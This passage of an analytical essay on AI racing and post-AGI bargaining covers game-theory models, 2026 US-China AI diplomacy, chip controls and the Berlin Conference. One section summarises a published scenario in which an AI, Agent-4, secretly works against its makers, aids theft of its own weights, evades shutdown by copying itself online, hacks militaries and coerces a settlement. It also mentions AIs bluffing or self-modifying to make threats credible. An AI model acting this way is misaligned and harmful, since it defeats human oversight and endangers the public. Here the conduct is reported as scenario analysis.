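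Land lasts far longer, but having more of it may not help much. Binder points out that many countries have enough raw materials for an enormous industrial base once they no longer need workers, and that mining accounts for only about 1 percent of output. Conquering a neighbor for its ore would gain a country little. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy, so if industry moves into space, everything on Earth will eventually be a tiny part of what there is to divide.

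Claims in space could be the most durable asset. If a country reaches 90 percent of world output because its technology is temporarily better, the others will catch up once it runs out of things to discover. But Forethought argues that its advantage could become permanent if it takes 90 percent of the solar system's resources while it is ahead. A country with 60 percent of world output might get only 60 percent of those resources, or it might get over 90 percent if the first to arrive can keep everyone else out. Forethought doesn't try to settle which is more likely. Nobody can occupy much of the solar system today, so the relevant strength is the ability to get there first once that becomes possible, which depends on industry and rockets that mostly don't exist yet.

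Weapons probably go out of date fastest, at least if AI is as powerful as Aschenbrenner expects. In *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, with new weapons and defenses repeatedly shifting the military balance. A missile built in 2026 might then be useless by the time terms are set. Binder adds that an automated economy could outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon, from artillery shells to drones.

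Nuclear weapons are the difficult case. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* contains a debate over whether AGI would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly give more people the means to cause destruction. Even if defenses eventually make old warheads harmless, there may be a dangerous period before then in which a trailing country could demand a deal. Its arsenal would matter because it could stop the leader from pulling further ahead, even if the same weapons would be worthless ten years later.

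### Pricing in an arms race without running one

Very capable bargainers might be able to settle without anyone building the weapons. This idea comes up in the discussion under *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, a LessWrong post about how AI systems could cooperate. One participant suggested that if destroying an AI that wants paperclips would take *X* resources, merging with it and spending *X*/2 on paperclips would be better. Another objected that the paperclip AI would then have a reason to make itself harder to destroy, so it would invest in defenses and weapons, and its rival would do the same.

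The reply was that the paperclip AI "doesn't need to invest anything", because both AIs could predict how an arms race or a war would go and what each would lose. They could then merge on terms that reflected the predicted result.

In the simple model of build-up, when strength alone decides the split and side 1 can build at half its rival's cost, a race leaves the sides with 44.4 and 11.1 out of 100, after each has spent 22.2. If they instead bargain before building anything, with that outcome as their disagreement point, Nash's rule gives side 1 50 + (44.4 − 11.1)/2 = 66.7 and side 2 33.3. This is the same division the race would have produced before costs, and each side saves the 22.2.

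To do this, they need to know what each would have to give up to gain strength, how that strength would affect their chances of winning, and how much each values the prize. They also have to be sure that the other side would have raced. Participants in the LessWrong discussion saw that a side with a secret advantage would have trouble proving it without giving it away. One proposed that the rival could promise that side a bigger share if the advantage passed an agreed test. Others replied that merely mentioning an advantage would help the rival guard against it, and that a trustworthy test might require both AIs to share all their information, so that they would almost have to merge before they could start bargaining.

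Another suggestion was to settle the terms with a simulated war, or a real one confined to 1 percent of the universe. That could resolve disagreements about who would win, but a side with a secret weapon might prefer to use it in a full war. A weaker AI could also pretend to be stronger, or drag out the talks while it caught up. The participant who thought an arms race unnecessary conceded that bargaining between AIs was a very hard problem "and we know almost nothing about it".

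Timing is also a problem, because AI systems able to make these forecasts would begin bargaining after today's governments and companies had already spent years building. A side that had more chips and missiles by then would have no reason to bargain as if it didn't. The argument could discourage a build-up now only if both sides believed that the future bargainers would ignore the build-up and work out what each side could have built from some earlier starting point.

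Even then, potential strength would be worth having. In the example, halving side 1's costs raises its share from 50 to 66.7, so it would pay up to 16.7 for whatever made that possible, such as cheaper electricity, better chip designs or more engineers. Its rival would want the same things. Both sides would save the cost of the missiles but might compete just as hard over the ability to make them.

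### Refusing to reward threats

An AI system might refuse to give a rival better terms just because the rival could hurt it. If everyone knew this in advance, no one would have a reason to build weapons to extract concessions from it. A participant in the LessWrong discussion raised a similar worry by comparing a merger with the paperclip AI to Britain's appeasement of Hitler. The rival has to believe the refusal before it builds the weapons. If it doesn't, or if it carries out its threat anyway, the AI suffers harm it could have avoided by conceding.

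It would also need to distinguish threats from ordinary strength. Under Nash's rule, side A gains as much by worsening side B's prospects without a deal as by improving its own by the same amount. If A has built factories that let it prosper alone, B has good reason to offer more, because A would otherwise be better off walking away. But if A has aimed missiles at B's cities and would fire them only because B refused its demands, B might reasonably ignore the threat.

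One test of whether A is making a threat is whether it would do the harmful thing even if it expected no concessions. This can be hard to judge, because missiles that A could use to threaten B might also let it seize B's mines, which A would want to do anyway. Export controls are also ambiguous, since a country might withhold chips to get a better deal, to stay ahead, or both. And an AI that could redesign itself might create a successor that really wanted to carry out the harm, so that its threat no longer looked like one. Refusing to give in to threats could therefore make purely destructive weapons less useful, but a side that could win a war or do well without a deal would still get better terms.

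### The assets that decided one imagined settlement

The AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario of rival labs explores several of these problems. Elaris Labs, an American company close behind OpenBrain, builds Elara-3, which does what people want. OpenBrain's AI, Agent-4, secretly works against its makers. It lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself and forms an alliance with China's leading AI, soon renamed Deep-2. After the US government shuts it down, Agent-4 spreads copies of itself across the internet and offers its services to dozens of governments.

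In November 2027, some governments put Agent-4 in charge of aiming drones and missiles, and it hacks into the military software of others. It also helps terrorist groups start making viruses, while Deep-2 gains control over much of China's military technology. The two AIs give themselves only a 10 percent chance of taking over the world, but they decide not to wait, because America has far more compute and will soon have a much better AI. By the end of December, Agent-4 has a share of the universe.

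The two get three quarters of space, but on that estimate they would have received about a tenth if the shares had followed the odds of victory, as in Alexander's value handshake. America's compute would probably have won the race given more time, but the AI Futures Project bases the settlement on how much damage each side could do immediately and how much it minded a war. Most of Agent-4's strength was also only weeks old, though Deep-2 relied on an arsenal that China had built earlier.

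Compute does affect how the two allies divide their share. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more compute and the trust of the Chinese government, which is much more powerful than any government hosting Agent-4. That trust is also a kind of strength, though a count of chips and missiles would not include it.

Elara-3 advises the White House that refusing to give in to these AIs' threats would not remove the danger, though dismissing such threats might normally be rational. The AIs don't fear retaliation as people do. They expect to become irrelevant if America keeps improving its AI, and they value control of whole galaxies enough to risk destruction, so they might well fight even if nobody would ever offer them concessions to stop.

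Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on the scenario, found the sudden grand treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic. He thought the United States might instead have kept racing and won everything, or a third world war might have broken out.

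## How much of the present race this expectation explains

The AI race would probably look much the same if nobody had thought about a post-AGI settlement. Companies want to make money from AI, and armed forces want to use it. Governments fear what a rival might do with it and enjoy the prestige of leading. Even a company that worries about safety has a reason to stay at the frontier if it thinks its competitors are careless. A skeptic would say that these motives are enough to explain the race, and that only a few forecasters and bloggers expect anyone to divide the future according to strength.

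Profit explains the largest sums. According to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending this year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, which together could reach $740 billion. The same four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. All four can sell or use what their data centers produce. Chips also lose importance so quickly that they make more sense as a source of revenue next year than as leverage in a distant settlement.

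The military motive doesn't depend on a settlement either. In the June essay that proposed a coalition of democracies, Amodei imagined a nation with 100 million AI "geniuses" that could assign 10 million each to military strategy, drone manufacturing, weapons research and intelligence. He thought a country three years behind might be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Anyone who believed this would race to avoid falling that far behind, whether or not they expected to negotiate afterward.

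Fear can drive a race even if it is mistaken. In Perry World House's collection on the AGI race, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. A first strike that disarms a nuclear power might be technically impossible, but a government that thought its rival would soon be capable of one might still attack first. James Fearon, whose work explains why a bargain is usually available to rivals, argues in the same collection that AGI won't end the nuclear powers' vulnerability to one another. If he is right, neither side can safely impose its will, and some kind of settlement becomes more likely. But leaders who disagree with him will still race to avoid domination.

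A formal model can also produce a race without any division at the end. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Both economies would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible once the model includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or misaligned AI.

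The timing also supports the skeptic. The United States worked to keep advanced chipmaking machines out of China during Trump's first term and imposed broad controls on AI chips in October 2022. *AI 2027*, which describes a treaty between two superintelligences, appeared two and a half years after those chip controls.

Expecting a settlement could still affect decisions at the margin. Suppose ordinary profits lead two sides to build 40 units of strength each, and the last unit just pays for itself. In the simple model, with λ at 1 and a prize of 100, one more unit would raise the value of a side's share by about 0.63. If the side thinks there is a 10 percent chance of such a settlement, the unit is worth an extra 0.06, like a 6 percent discount on its price, which would encourage a bit more building. But if a very patient side values the prize at 1,000, the same chance adds 0.63 per unit,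 which could change its plans considerably. The expectation should therefore have the least influence on companies that answer to shareholders, and the most on anyone who cares about the distant future and takes AGI seriously.

### What the racers say they want

People who say they want to be ahead in AI can mean different things. They may want an advantage they can use in talks or a crisis in the next few years. They may expect their side to dominate and set the rules without sharing control. Or they may expect a settlement after AGI and want a larger share of what it divides. Only this last expectation creates the incentive to build up strength for a settlement.

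American officials talk mostly about winning. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that President Trump has called beating China the main thing that matters in the AI race. Trump agreed in September to an alert system for AI incidents but was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Both positions are consistent with an expectation of dominance, although beating a rival is also a popular political promise.

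Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI talks, has given a more defensive reason. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that after the November summit he said American labs needed to keep their lead as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks, which is a near-term advantage. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes him rejecting a pause in September: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". This is the reasoning of Root's prisoner's dilemma, and it would apply even if the two countries had nothing to divide.

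Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has ruled out one possible route to a settlement. When the US and China set up their dialogue, he wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). A government might say this because it expected to dominate, or because it expected to bargain later and didn't want to limit its options now.

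President Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session in April 2025 that China should "face up to the gap" in basic theory and key technologies and "firmly seize the initiative in AI". *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025) quotes these remarks as evidence that the Communist Party seeks "run-the-table dominance", but Chhabra was speaking for an American company that competes with Chinese ones. The remarks also fit the more modest aim of depending less on American chips, and they support a desire for near-term leverage at least as well as an expectation of dominance.

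Xi has also said that AI must always stay under human control, and at the November summit he urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Chinese state television was less conciliatory before the September talks. It said in a post discussed by the Center for American Progress that negotiators should separate genuine security threats from "merely technological competition", and that America should show its rules worked on its own companies before asking China to accept them. Both demands concern the terms of present talks, so they count as near-term leverage.

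State media and other Chinese commentators also claimed that Washington wanted to negotiate because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, Asia Times (2026) reports. They pointed to the AI partnerships that China had formed with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July. That is also an argument about leverage today, and it suggests that some people in Beijing see allies, as well as chips, as a source of strength.

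Smaller states might have the best reason to think about a division, since they would probably have no part in a deal between two superpowers unless they had something to offer. They can now choose between rival groupings. China launched a World AI Cooperation Organization this year, while the United States leads a supply-chain initiative called Pax Silica. States might join either to gain a say in a settlement, or to get cheap models, chips or investment, and membership lists don't show which. Evidence of these governments' stated motives is missing.

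Among companies, Anthropic has explained its geopolitical aims most fully. In his June essay, Amodei expects AI to become "the dominant source of military and economic power for any nation". He wants the coalition of democracies to "contain and outcompete" repressive governments, not to divide anything with them, so the motive he describes is expected dominance. Chhabra likewise told senators that the country leading in AI would shape the global order of the 21st century. But he also called China's lack of advanced chipmaking machines "a decisive point of strategic leverage", and leverage is a nearer-term aim. The "favorable terms" in Anthropic's *2028* paper are also mainly about leverage.

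Chhabra came closest to describing an arsenal for later bargaining when he discussed industrial capacity. China's manufacturing and defense industries are more than twice the size of America's, and its shipbuilding capacity is more than 200 times as large. Chhabra warned that this could leave China far better placed to use powerful AI for "military mobilization and compellence" (compellence is the use of threats to make another country do something). He wanted America to prepare its own industry to overtake China's as powerful AI arrives. He was concerned with strength that would be useful after a breakthrough in AI, but he linked it to deterrence and didn't mention dividing resources.

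Other industry statements are about companies being unable to stop alone. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international efforts to pace AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Anthropic said the world would benefit from having a verifiable way to coordinate the pace as soon as possible. These companies blame competition for the speed of the race, as the skeptic does.

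None of these statements clearly describes an expected division after AGI. The closest is still the offer to China that Aschenbrenner proposed after leaving OpenAI. Finding no clear case would be stronger evidence if the statements were more varied, but most are American, several come from Anthropic, and almost all were written for the public.

### What governments have done

The two governments met often in 2026 and agreed on little that would affect the race. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that they expect to meet again in Miami in December. The first two meetings produced a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods, an extension of their trade truce to January 10, 2027, and a promise to communicate better about AI risks.

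In Washington, Trump and Xi set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, which some people compared to the Cold War "red telephone". The White House didn't explain what would count as an incident. It announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese government's version of the agreement still called it AI (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could help prevent disputes from escalating.

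Trump and Xi made a more specific promise in Shenzhen. By Bessent's account, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. This goes further than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. Bessent had also expected the dialogue to cover how each side tests advanced models before release. All of this is about handling AI safely, and Bessent stressed that the promise on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition".

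The competition continued separately. On November 19, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, a new American rule on renting chips took effect. It requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Until then, Chinese labs could use Nvidia's chips in foreign data centers without importing them. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot, a leading Chinese lab, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

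If Washington mainly wanted leverage in the talks, we would expect it to offer at some point to relax these controls in return for something. The announced agreements contain no such trade. AsiaOne reports that the H200, an older Nvidia chip, remained the most advanced one Chinese buyers could get with a license, after Trump took what Bessent called a "very firm line". This fits better with Washington wanting to stay ahead than with it wanting to bargain soon. Washington could also be saving the leverage for a bigger negotiation later, but nothing in the officials' statements supports that explanation over the simpler one.

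China has also begun to guard its own technology. On October 16 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would restrict companies from deploying certain models abroad, but foreigners could still use them through websites and apps. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

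The draft exempts anything that is already public, including open-source models. A country hoarding strength for a settlement would have good reason not to release models that its rival can download and study. Open models might win China influence and customers, but they do little to widen a gap with the United States. The commerce ministry said that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse and that companies could still freely export most AI technology.

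### What a six-week delay costs

Anthropic's recent behavior is evidence against the idea that strength comes before everything else. On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining (the long first stage of building it) by at least six weeks, until January. The company wanted time to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research continues, but Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. It has also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

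This is a real sacrifice for a company with competitors close behind. It went further than the pauses in July, when OpenAI and Anthropic stopped training some models after hacking incidents and largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards. Still, its effect on the overall race is tiny. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, estimates that the training delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days.

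A short delay is also weak evidence of motive, because a company that has been building at about the right rate for its own purposes loses little by delaying. In the simple model, a side gives up almost nothing by dropping the last unit, so a modest concern for safety would be enough to make it do so. America's position also depends on several companies, and not all of them stopped.

Waiting would put a side much further behind if AI were already transforming industry. If production doubled once a year, a side that paused for six weeks would fall about 8 percent behind. If production doubled every five weeks, its rival's output would more than double during the pause. Choosing to wait under those conditions would be strong evidence that a company or government didn't expect relative strength to settle its future, or that it feared an accident more than a smaller share.

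### Observations that would separate the motives

A data center looks the same from outside whether its owner wants profit, weapons or a stronger position in future talks. Similarly, in the Perry World House collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that arms control inspectors would struggle to tell military and civilian uses of AI apart because the two are so closely integrated and often so similar. Motives are easier to identify when they lead to different actions.

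A side that expects the winner to take everything should give up once it can't win, whereas one that expects a settlement should keep spending to get a share. China keeps investing heavily in AI despite being behind, which fits the second pattern. But its leaders may still think they can win, and they have plenty of uses for the second-best AI, including commerce and domestic policing. Continued spending would help distinguish the two expectations only if a country or company had clearly lost and was still spending far more than its AI could earn.

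Another sign would be investment in things that help in bargaining but earn poor returns. China may be doing some of this. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200 chips because they were trying to build their own chip industry, in which he thought they were "probably many years behind". Turning down better chips to develop worse ones is expensive, but it would give China a supply that no rival could cut off, improving its disagreement point in any future negotiation. An independent supply would also protect China against further American export controls, which are already a threat and could explain the investment without any expectation of a distant settlement.

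China's electricity supply is similar. Chhabra told the Senate that China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as America, and that it keeps 80 to 100 percent more than it needs, compared with about 15 percent for a typical American regional grid. Spare power plants would be very valuable to a country that suddenly wanted to run millions more chips and robots. But China treats AI data centers as a convenient use for surplus power, which suggests that it didn't build the plants with AGI in mind.

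Early claims to land or space would be more revealing, as long as what was claimed had no profitable use for decades. Filling an orbit with satellites to sell internet access has an ordinary commercial motive. A government that tries to secure rights to distant asteroids before anyone can mine them is at least thinking about who will own what later, though it might only want prestige. The AI agreements and chip rules of 2026 don't cover territory or orbits, so they don't show whether anyone is making claims for this reason.

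The clearest test would be an offer of a fixed share. If either the United States or China refused the other's offer of an equal and enforceable division of the future, the refusal would show that it expected to do better, but not whether it expected to win everything or to negotiate a larger share. A second offer, of a guaranteed 75 percent, could help distinguish the two. A side that expected its strength to secure 70 percent in a settlement should accept, while one that was certain of total victory should refuse. The announced results of the 2026 talks include no offer of a fixed share, so neither government has publicly had to accept or refuse one.

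Secrecy could also help distinguish the motives. A side that wants better terms in a settlement needs its rival to know how strong it is, so it should advertise its data centers and demonstrate some of its weapons, while a side planning to take control by surprise should hide them. This test is weak because companies also advertise their computing power to impress investors, and governments also display weapons to deter attacks.

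### Why silence is weak evidence

A government has little to gain by announcing that it is building up in order to claim a larger share of the future. Its rival would probably build more in response. Other countries might form a coalition against it, and some of its own citizens might ask why their leaders were preparing to divide up space. A company that said the same thing would alarm regulators and gain no customers. "We must beat China" and "we must catch up with America" are much better public justifications for most of the same spending.

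Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a government is building partly for a settlement. If a government with this motive would admit it in public only one time in twenty, and a government without it never would, then hearing no admission lowers the estimate only to about 19 percent. Private documents would be more informative. If a government with the motive had an even chance of mentioning it in an internal strategy paper, finding no mention there would lower the estimate to 11 percent.

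Private papers may be worth checking, because Dulles made his 1955 case for bargaining from strength in a memo, and someone who read only his speeches might have missed it.

But people don't always hide a wish to bargain from strength. McGuire and Anthropic both argue openly that a larger American lead would produce better agreements with China, and Aschenbrenner published his plan for an offer to a losing rival. They could say this without much embarrassment, so the lack of similar statements about dividing resources after AGI is probably some evidence that few people are racing with that in mind. Many officials may not have considered the question. That could change as AGI gets closer, and a government that began to plan for a settlement could redirect chips, factories and weapons it had bought for other reasons.

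## Whether a rule that ignores strength would reduce the build-up

In the simple model, two equal rivals build nothing if strength won't affect how they divide the prize. This follows almost automatically from the assumption that both sides will keep to the rule. Real negotiators usually pay some attention to what each side could get by fighting. Economists have studied whether giving this less weight would lead to fewer weapons and leave both sides better off.

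### Three ways to divide disputed land

*Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) models two sides that each own some land securely and dispute another piece. As in the guns-and-goods model, each side first splits its labor between guns and goods. They then divide the disputed land by a rule both knew in advance. If they fail to agree, they fight, and the winner takes all of the disputed land.

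If a side's labor stays the same, each extra unit of land adds less to its output than the last. Each side would therefore rather have a guaranteed share of the land equal to its chance of victory than gamble on getting all of it.

The division rules use three quantities for each side. *U*, its disagreement payoff, is what it expects from fighting. *W*, its ideal payoff, is the most it could get from a settlement its rival would still accept. *V* is what it gets from the settlement.

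| Rule | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Split the surplus | *V*<sub>1</sub> − *U*<sub>1</sub> = *V*<sub>2</sub> − *U*<sub>2</sub> | Both gain equally compared with fighting |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (*V*<sub>1</sub> − *U*<sub>1</sub>)/(*W*<sub>1</sub> − *U*<sub>1</sub>) = (*V*<sub>2</sub> − *U*<sub>2</sub>)/(*W*<sub>2</sub> − *U*<sub>2</sub>) | Both get the same fraction of their largest possible gain |
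| Equal sacrifice | *W*<sub>1</sub> − *V*<sub>1</sub> = *W*<sub>2</sub> − *V*<sub>2</sub> | Both fall equally far short of their ideal |

A simplified example shows how the rules differ. Suppose the sides dispute 100 acres and own no other land, and *x* acres are worth 10√*x* to either side. All the land is worth 100, and half of it is worth about 71. Side 1 would win a war six times in ten, so fighting is worth 60 to side 1 and 40 to side 2. Side 1 would settle for as little as 36 acres, which are worth 60, and side 2 for as little as 16. The most side 1 could get by agreement (its ideal) is therefore 84 acres, worth 91.7, and side 2's ideal is 64 acres, worth 80.

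If the sides split the surplus, side 1 gets 64 acres, worth 80 to it, and side 2 gets 36, worth 60. Each is 20 better off than if it fought. The other rules give side 1 less. The table also shows how much two equally strong sides would build under each rule if a gun cost 1 and each side's chance of winning equalled its share of the guns, as in the simple model.

| Rule | Side 1's acres with 60 percent odds | Equal sides each build | Equal sides each keep |
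|---|---|---|---|
| Split the surplus | 64 | 25 | 45.7 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 60.7 | 19 | 51.7 |
| Equal sacrifice | 58.2 | 14.4 | 56.3 |

Equal rivals divide the land 50–50 under every rule, so the rules differ only in how much the rivals waste on guns. Anbarci and colleagues proved the same ranking for identical sides under fairly general assumptions about production and fighting. Both sides are best off under the equal-sacrifice rule and worst off under the rule that splits the surplus.

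A side that makes a gun produces less, which leaves less for the two sides to share. When they split the surplus, both bear that loss, but the side with the gun gets the whole benefit of a stronger claim. Under equal sacrifice, the gun lowers its owner's ideal payoff and therefore weakens the owner's claim. It helps the owner only indirectly, by making the rival willing to accept less, which lowers the rival's ideal payoff.

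Even equal sacrifice gives some weight to strength. In the example, it leads to as much building as a strength weight of about 0.58 does in the simple model. But a rule that only reduces the weight given to strength also saves resources, which is encouraging for anyone who doubts that great powers would agree to ignore strength completely.

### When the sides are very different

The two sides can prefer different rules when one is much stronger, because the rule then changes who gets the land as well as how much they spend. If side 1 in the example could make guns at a quarter of its rival's cost, it would keep 72.5 under equal sacrifice and 71.9 by splitting the surplus, so both sides would still prefer equal sacrifice. At a tenth of the cost, side 1 would keep 81.3 under equal sacrifice and 84.5 by splitting the surplus, while its rival would keep 30 and 11.4. Side 1 would then prefer splitting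 the surplus, and its rival would prefer equal sacrifice.

Anbarci and colleagues couldn't solve the unequal case in general, so they studied it with numerical examples. The sides had to differ substantially before the ranking failed. Neither of the other two rules was ever best for both sides. The ranking could also fail when the disputed land was unimportant, probably because neither side builds many guns over a small prize. A better rule then saves too little on guns to make up for any land one side loses under it.

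A country that expects an enormous lead in AI would have reason to resist a rule that gives less weight to strength. Two countries that expect to be roughly equal, or don't know which of them will be ahead, should find such a rule easier to accept.

Anbarci and colleagues suggest that such a rule might exist without a treaty, as a norm against making threats. Diplomats often condemn threats while their own countries arm, and this may help maintain the norm even though it looks hypocritical. If negotiators give less to those who threaten, countries have less reason to arm. Anbarci and colleagues don't measure whether countries with stronger norms buy fewer weapons, so this remains an interpretation of the model.

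### How trade changes the result

Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2017), in *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, added trade. In their model, two countries divide a resource, and each uses its share to make a different product. Consumers in both countries are better off with some of each product, so the countries trade if they settle, and a war would end that trade.

The results depend on how valuable trade is. Suppose half the resource with trade is worth the same as all of it without trade. According to the paper's formulas, countries that expected a war would each spend half their resources on arms. Under Nash's rule, each would spend a fifth. If they split the surplus, each might spend a third or nothing, since both outcomes are stable. Under equal sacrifice, they would spend nothing.

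Equal sacrifice leads to an unarmed peace here because each country would ideally leave its rival enough of the resource to be a good trading partner, rather than take as much as it can. Extra guns don't change that ideal, so they don't change the division. But under Nash's rule, extra guns always improve a country's disagreement payoff and win it a larger share, so there is always some arming.

If trade is worth less than this, the countries arm under all three rules, though less than they would for a war, and they arm least under equal sacrifice. This matters for a settlement after AGI because each side's robots might be able to make nearly everything it wanted, so the sides might gain too little from trade to support an unarmed peace. But if the sides were good at different things or had access to different materials, they might do better by protecting the trade than by competing over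 the division.

Garfinkel and Syropoulos warn that their results might not hold if the countries have to divide the resource again later, because a war could then end the repeated arming, as in Skaperdas's repeated model.

### Why a little strength might still be necessary

If neither side had any weapons, a side that secretly made a few could take everything. *Governance and Norms as Determinants of Arming* (Garfinkel, McBride and Skaperdas, 2012) examines this danger in a model almost identical to the simple model. The weight that the division gives to strength is also adjustable there, but either side can reject the division and fight.

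Suppose the rule splits the prize evenly, whatever each side has built. If neither side is armed, either can accept half the prize in peace or buy a single gun and take whatever survives the fighting. The even split is therefore stable only if a war would destroy at least half the prize. When a war would destroy less, giving some weight to strength in the split makes peace safer, because both sides then have a reason to keep enough weapons to discourage an attack.

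If a fraction *s* of the prize would survive a war, and *s* is more than one half, the lowest stable weight is 1 − 2√(*s*(1 − *s*)).

| Part of the prize a war would destroy | Lowest stable strength weight | Each side builds, for a prize of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent or more | 0 | 0 |
| 40 percent | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| 20 percent | 0.2 | 5 |
| 10 percent | 0.4 | 10 |
| 5 percent | 0.56 | 14 |

When a war would destroy 20 percent, for example, each side builds 5 and keeps 45. A side that planned to attack would do best by building 15. It would win three times in four, which is worth 60 on average, and subtracting the 15 it put into weapons leaves 45, the same as it gets by settling. If the settlement gave strength any less weight, its rival would build fewer weapons and attacking would leave it better off than settling.

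A nuclear war could easily destroy more than half of what the United States and China were dividing, which would help to protect an even split. A cyberattack that captured a rival's data centers intact might destroy almost nothing. If AI made that kind of attack possible, a rule that ignored strength would be more dangerous without some other protection. In a study of outside intervention in wars, Meirowitz and Morelli similarly found that making war less destructive across the board increases the probability of conflict.

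The problem is worse with more than two sides. If five unarmed sides each expected a fifth of the prize, one of them could gain by attacking the others unless the fighting destroyed at least four fifths of it. But if inspectors could detect an unusual build-up early enough for the other sides to respond, all sides could safely keep fewer weapons than the model implies.

### What happens when people play these games

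*Parity Promotes Peace* (Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields, 2014) tested whether people would accept a rule that ignores strength. The researchers paired 180 university students to compete for a prize worth 100 tokens. Each player could spend tokens to improve the odds of winning, but the stronger player's spending counted for more. In some sessions, the players could first agree to let a binding, fair coin flip decide who got the prize. If either refused, they competed.

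In theory, the stronger player should accept the coin flip only if its advantage is below about 2.41 to 1, the same threshold as in the simple model. Kimbrough and colleagues tested advantages of 1.5 to 1 and 4 to 1.

| Stronger player's advantage | Predicted use of the coin flip | Actual use | Prize left after spending, without the option of a flip | With the option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 1 | Always | 63 percent | 44.9 | 75.8 |
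| 4 to 1 | Never | 40 percent | 54.8 | 76.1 |

The coin flip prevented a lot of waste even when the players were very unequal, which is better than the theory predicts. But the stronger players in the unequal pairs refused the flip more often as they gained experience. The students were also playing for small amounts of money, and a government that expected to win a large part of the future might be much less willing to leave it to chance.

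Many players accepted a loss in the coin flip even when they could ignore the result and compete anyway. *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution* (Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues, 2013) found that pairs of equally strong players avoided conflict between 20 and 54 percent of the time, depending on the version of the game, although selfish players should never have avoided it.

The players in these games couldn't build up strength before deciding whether to flip the coin. *Bargaining Power with Endogenous Surplus* (Clarke and Sopher, 2017) describes an experiment closer to the situation before a settlement. Players first divided their tokens between defense and a joint fund, then bargained over the fund. If they failed to agree, one player won the whole fund in a drawing, with odds that depended on how much each had spent on defense. Most spent more on defense than the theory predicted,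 but many then compromised when the drawing would have paid better.

This suggests that people would waste even more on a build-up than the simple model predicts, so a rule that discouraged it could save more. It could also mean that people like to be well armed whatever the rule. Clarke and Sopher didn't compare rules that gave strength different weights, so we can't use their experiment to tell these explanations apart.

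### The rule for claiming Africa

At a conference in Berlin from November 1884 to February 1885, European governments negotiated a rule for dividing Africa that rewarded something they could build. Fourteen states took part, including the United States and the Ottoman Empire, and they didn't consult any African representatives. They hoped to protect trade on the Congo and Niger rivers and to avoid fighting one another over new colonies.

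Articles 34 and 35 of the *General Act of the Berlin Conference on West Africa, 26 February 1885* required a power that took new land on the African coast to notify the other signatories, so that they could make claims of their own. The power also had to establish enough authority there to protect existing rights and, where agreed, freedom of trade. This second requirement became known as effective occupation.

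The German Foreign Office's *General Act of the Berlin West Africa Conference, 26 February 1885* says that raising a flag was no longer enough to claim territory, and that the colonial powers therefore extended their control from the coast deep into the continent. If so, the powers responded to the rule by expanding the control it rewarded, and Africans lost their freedom and often their lives as a result.

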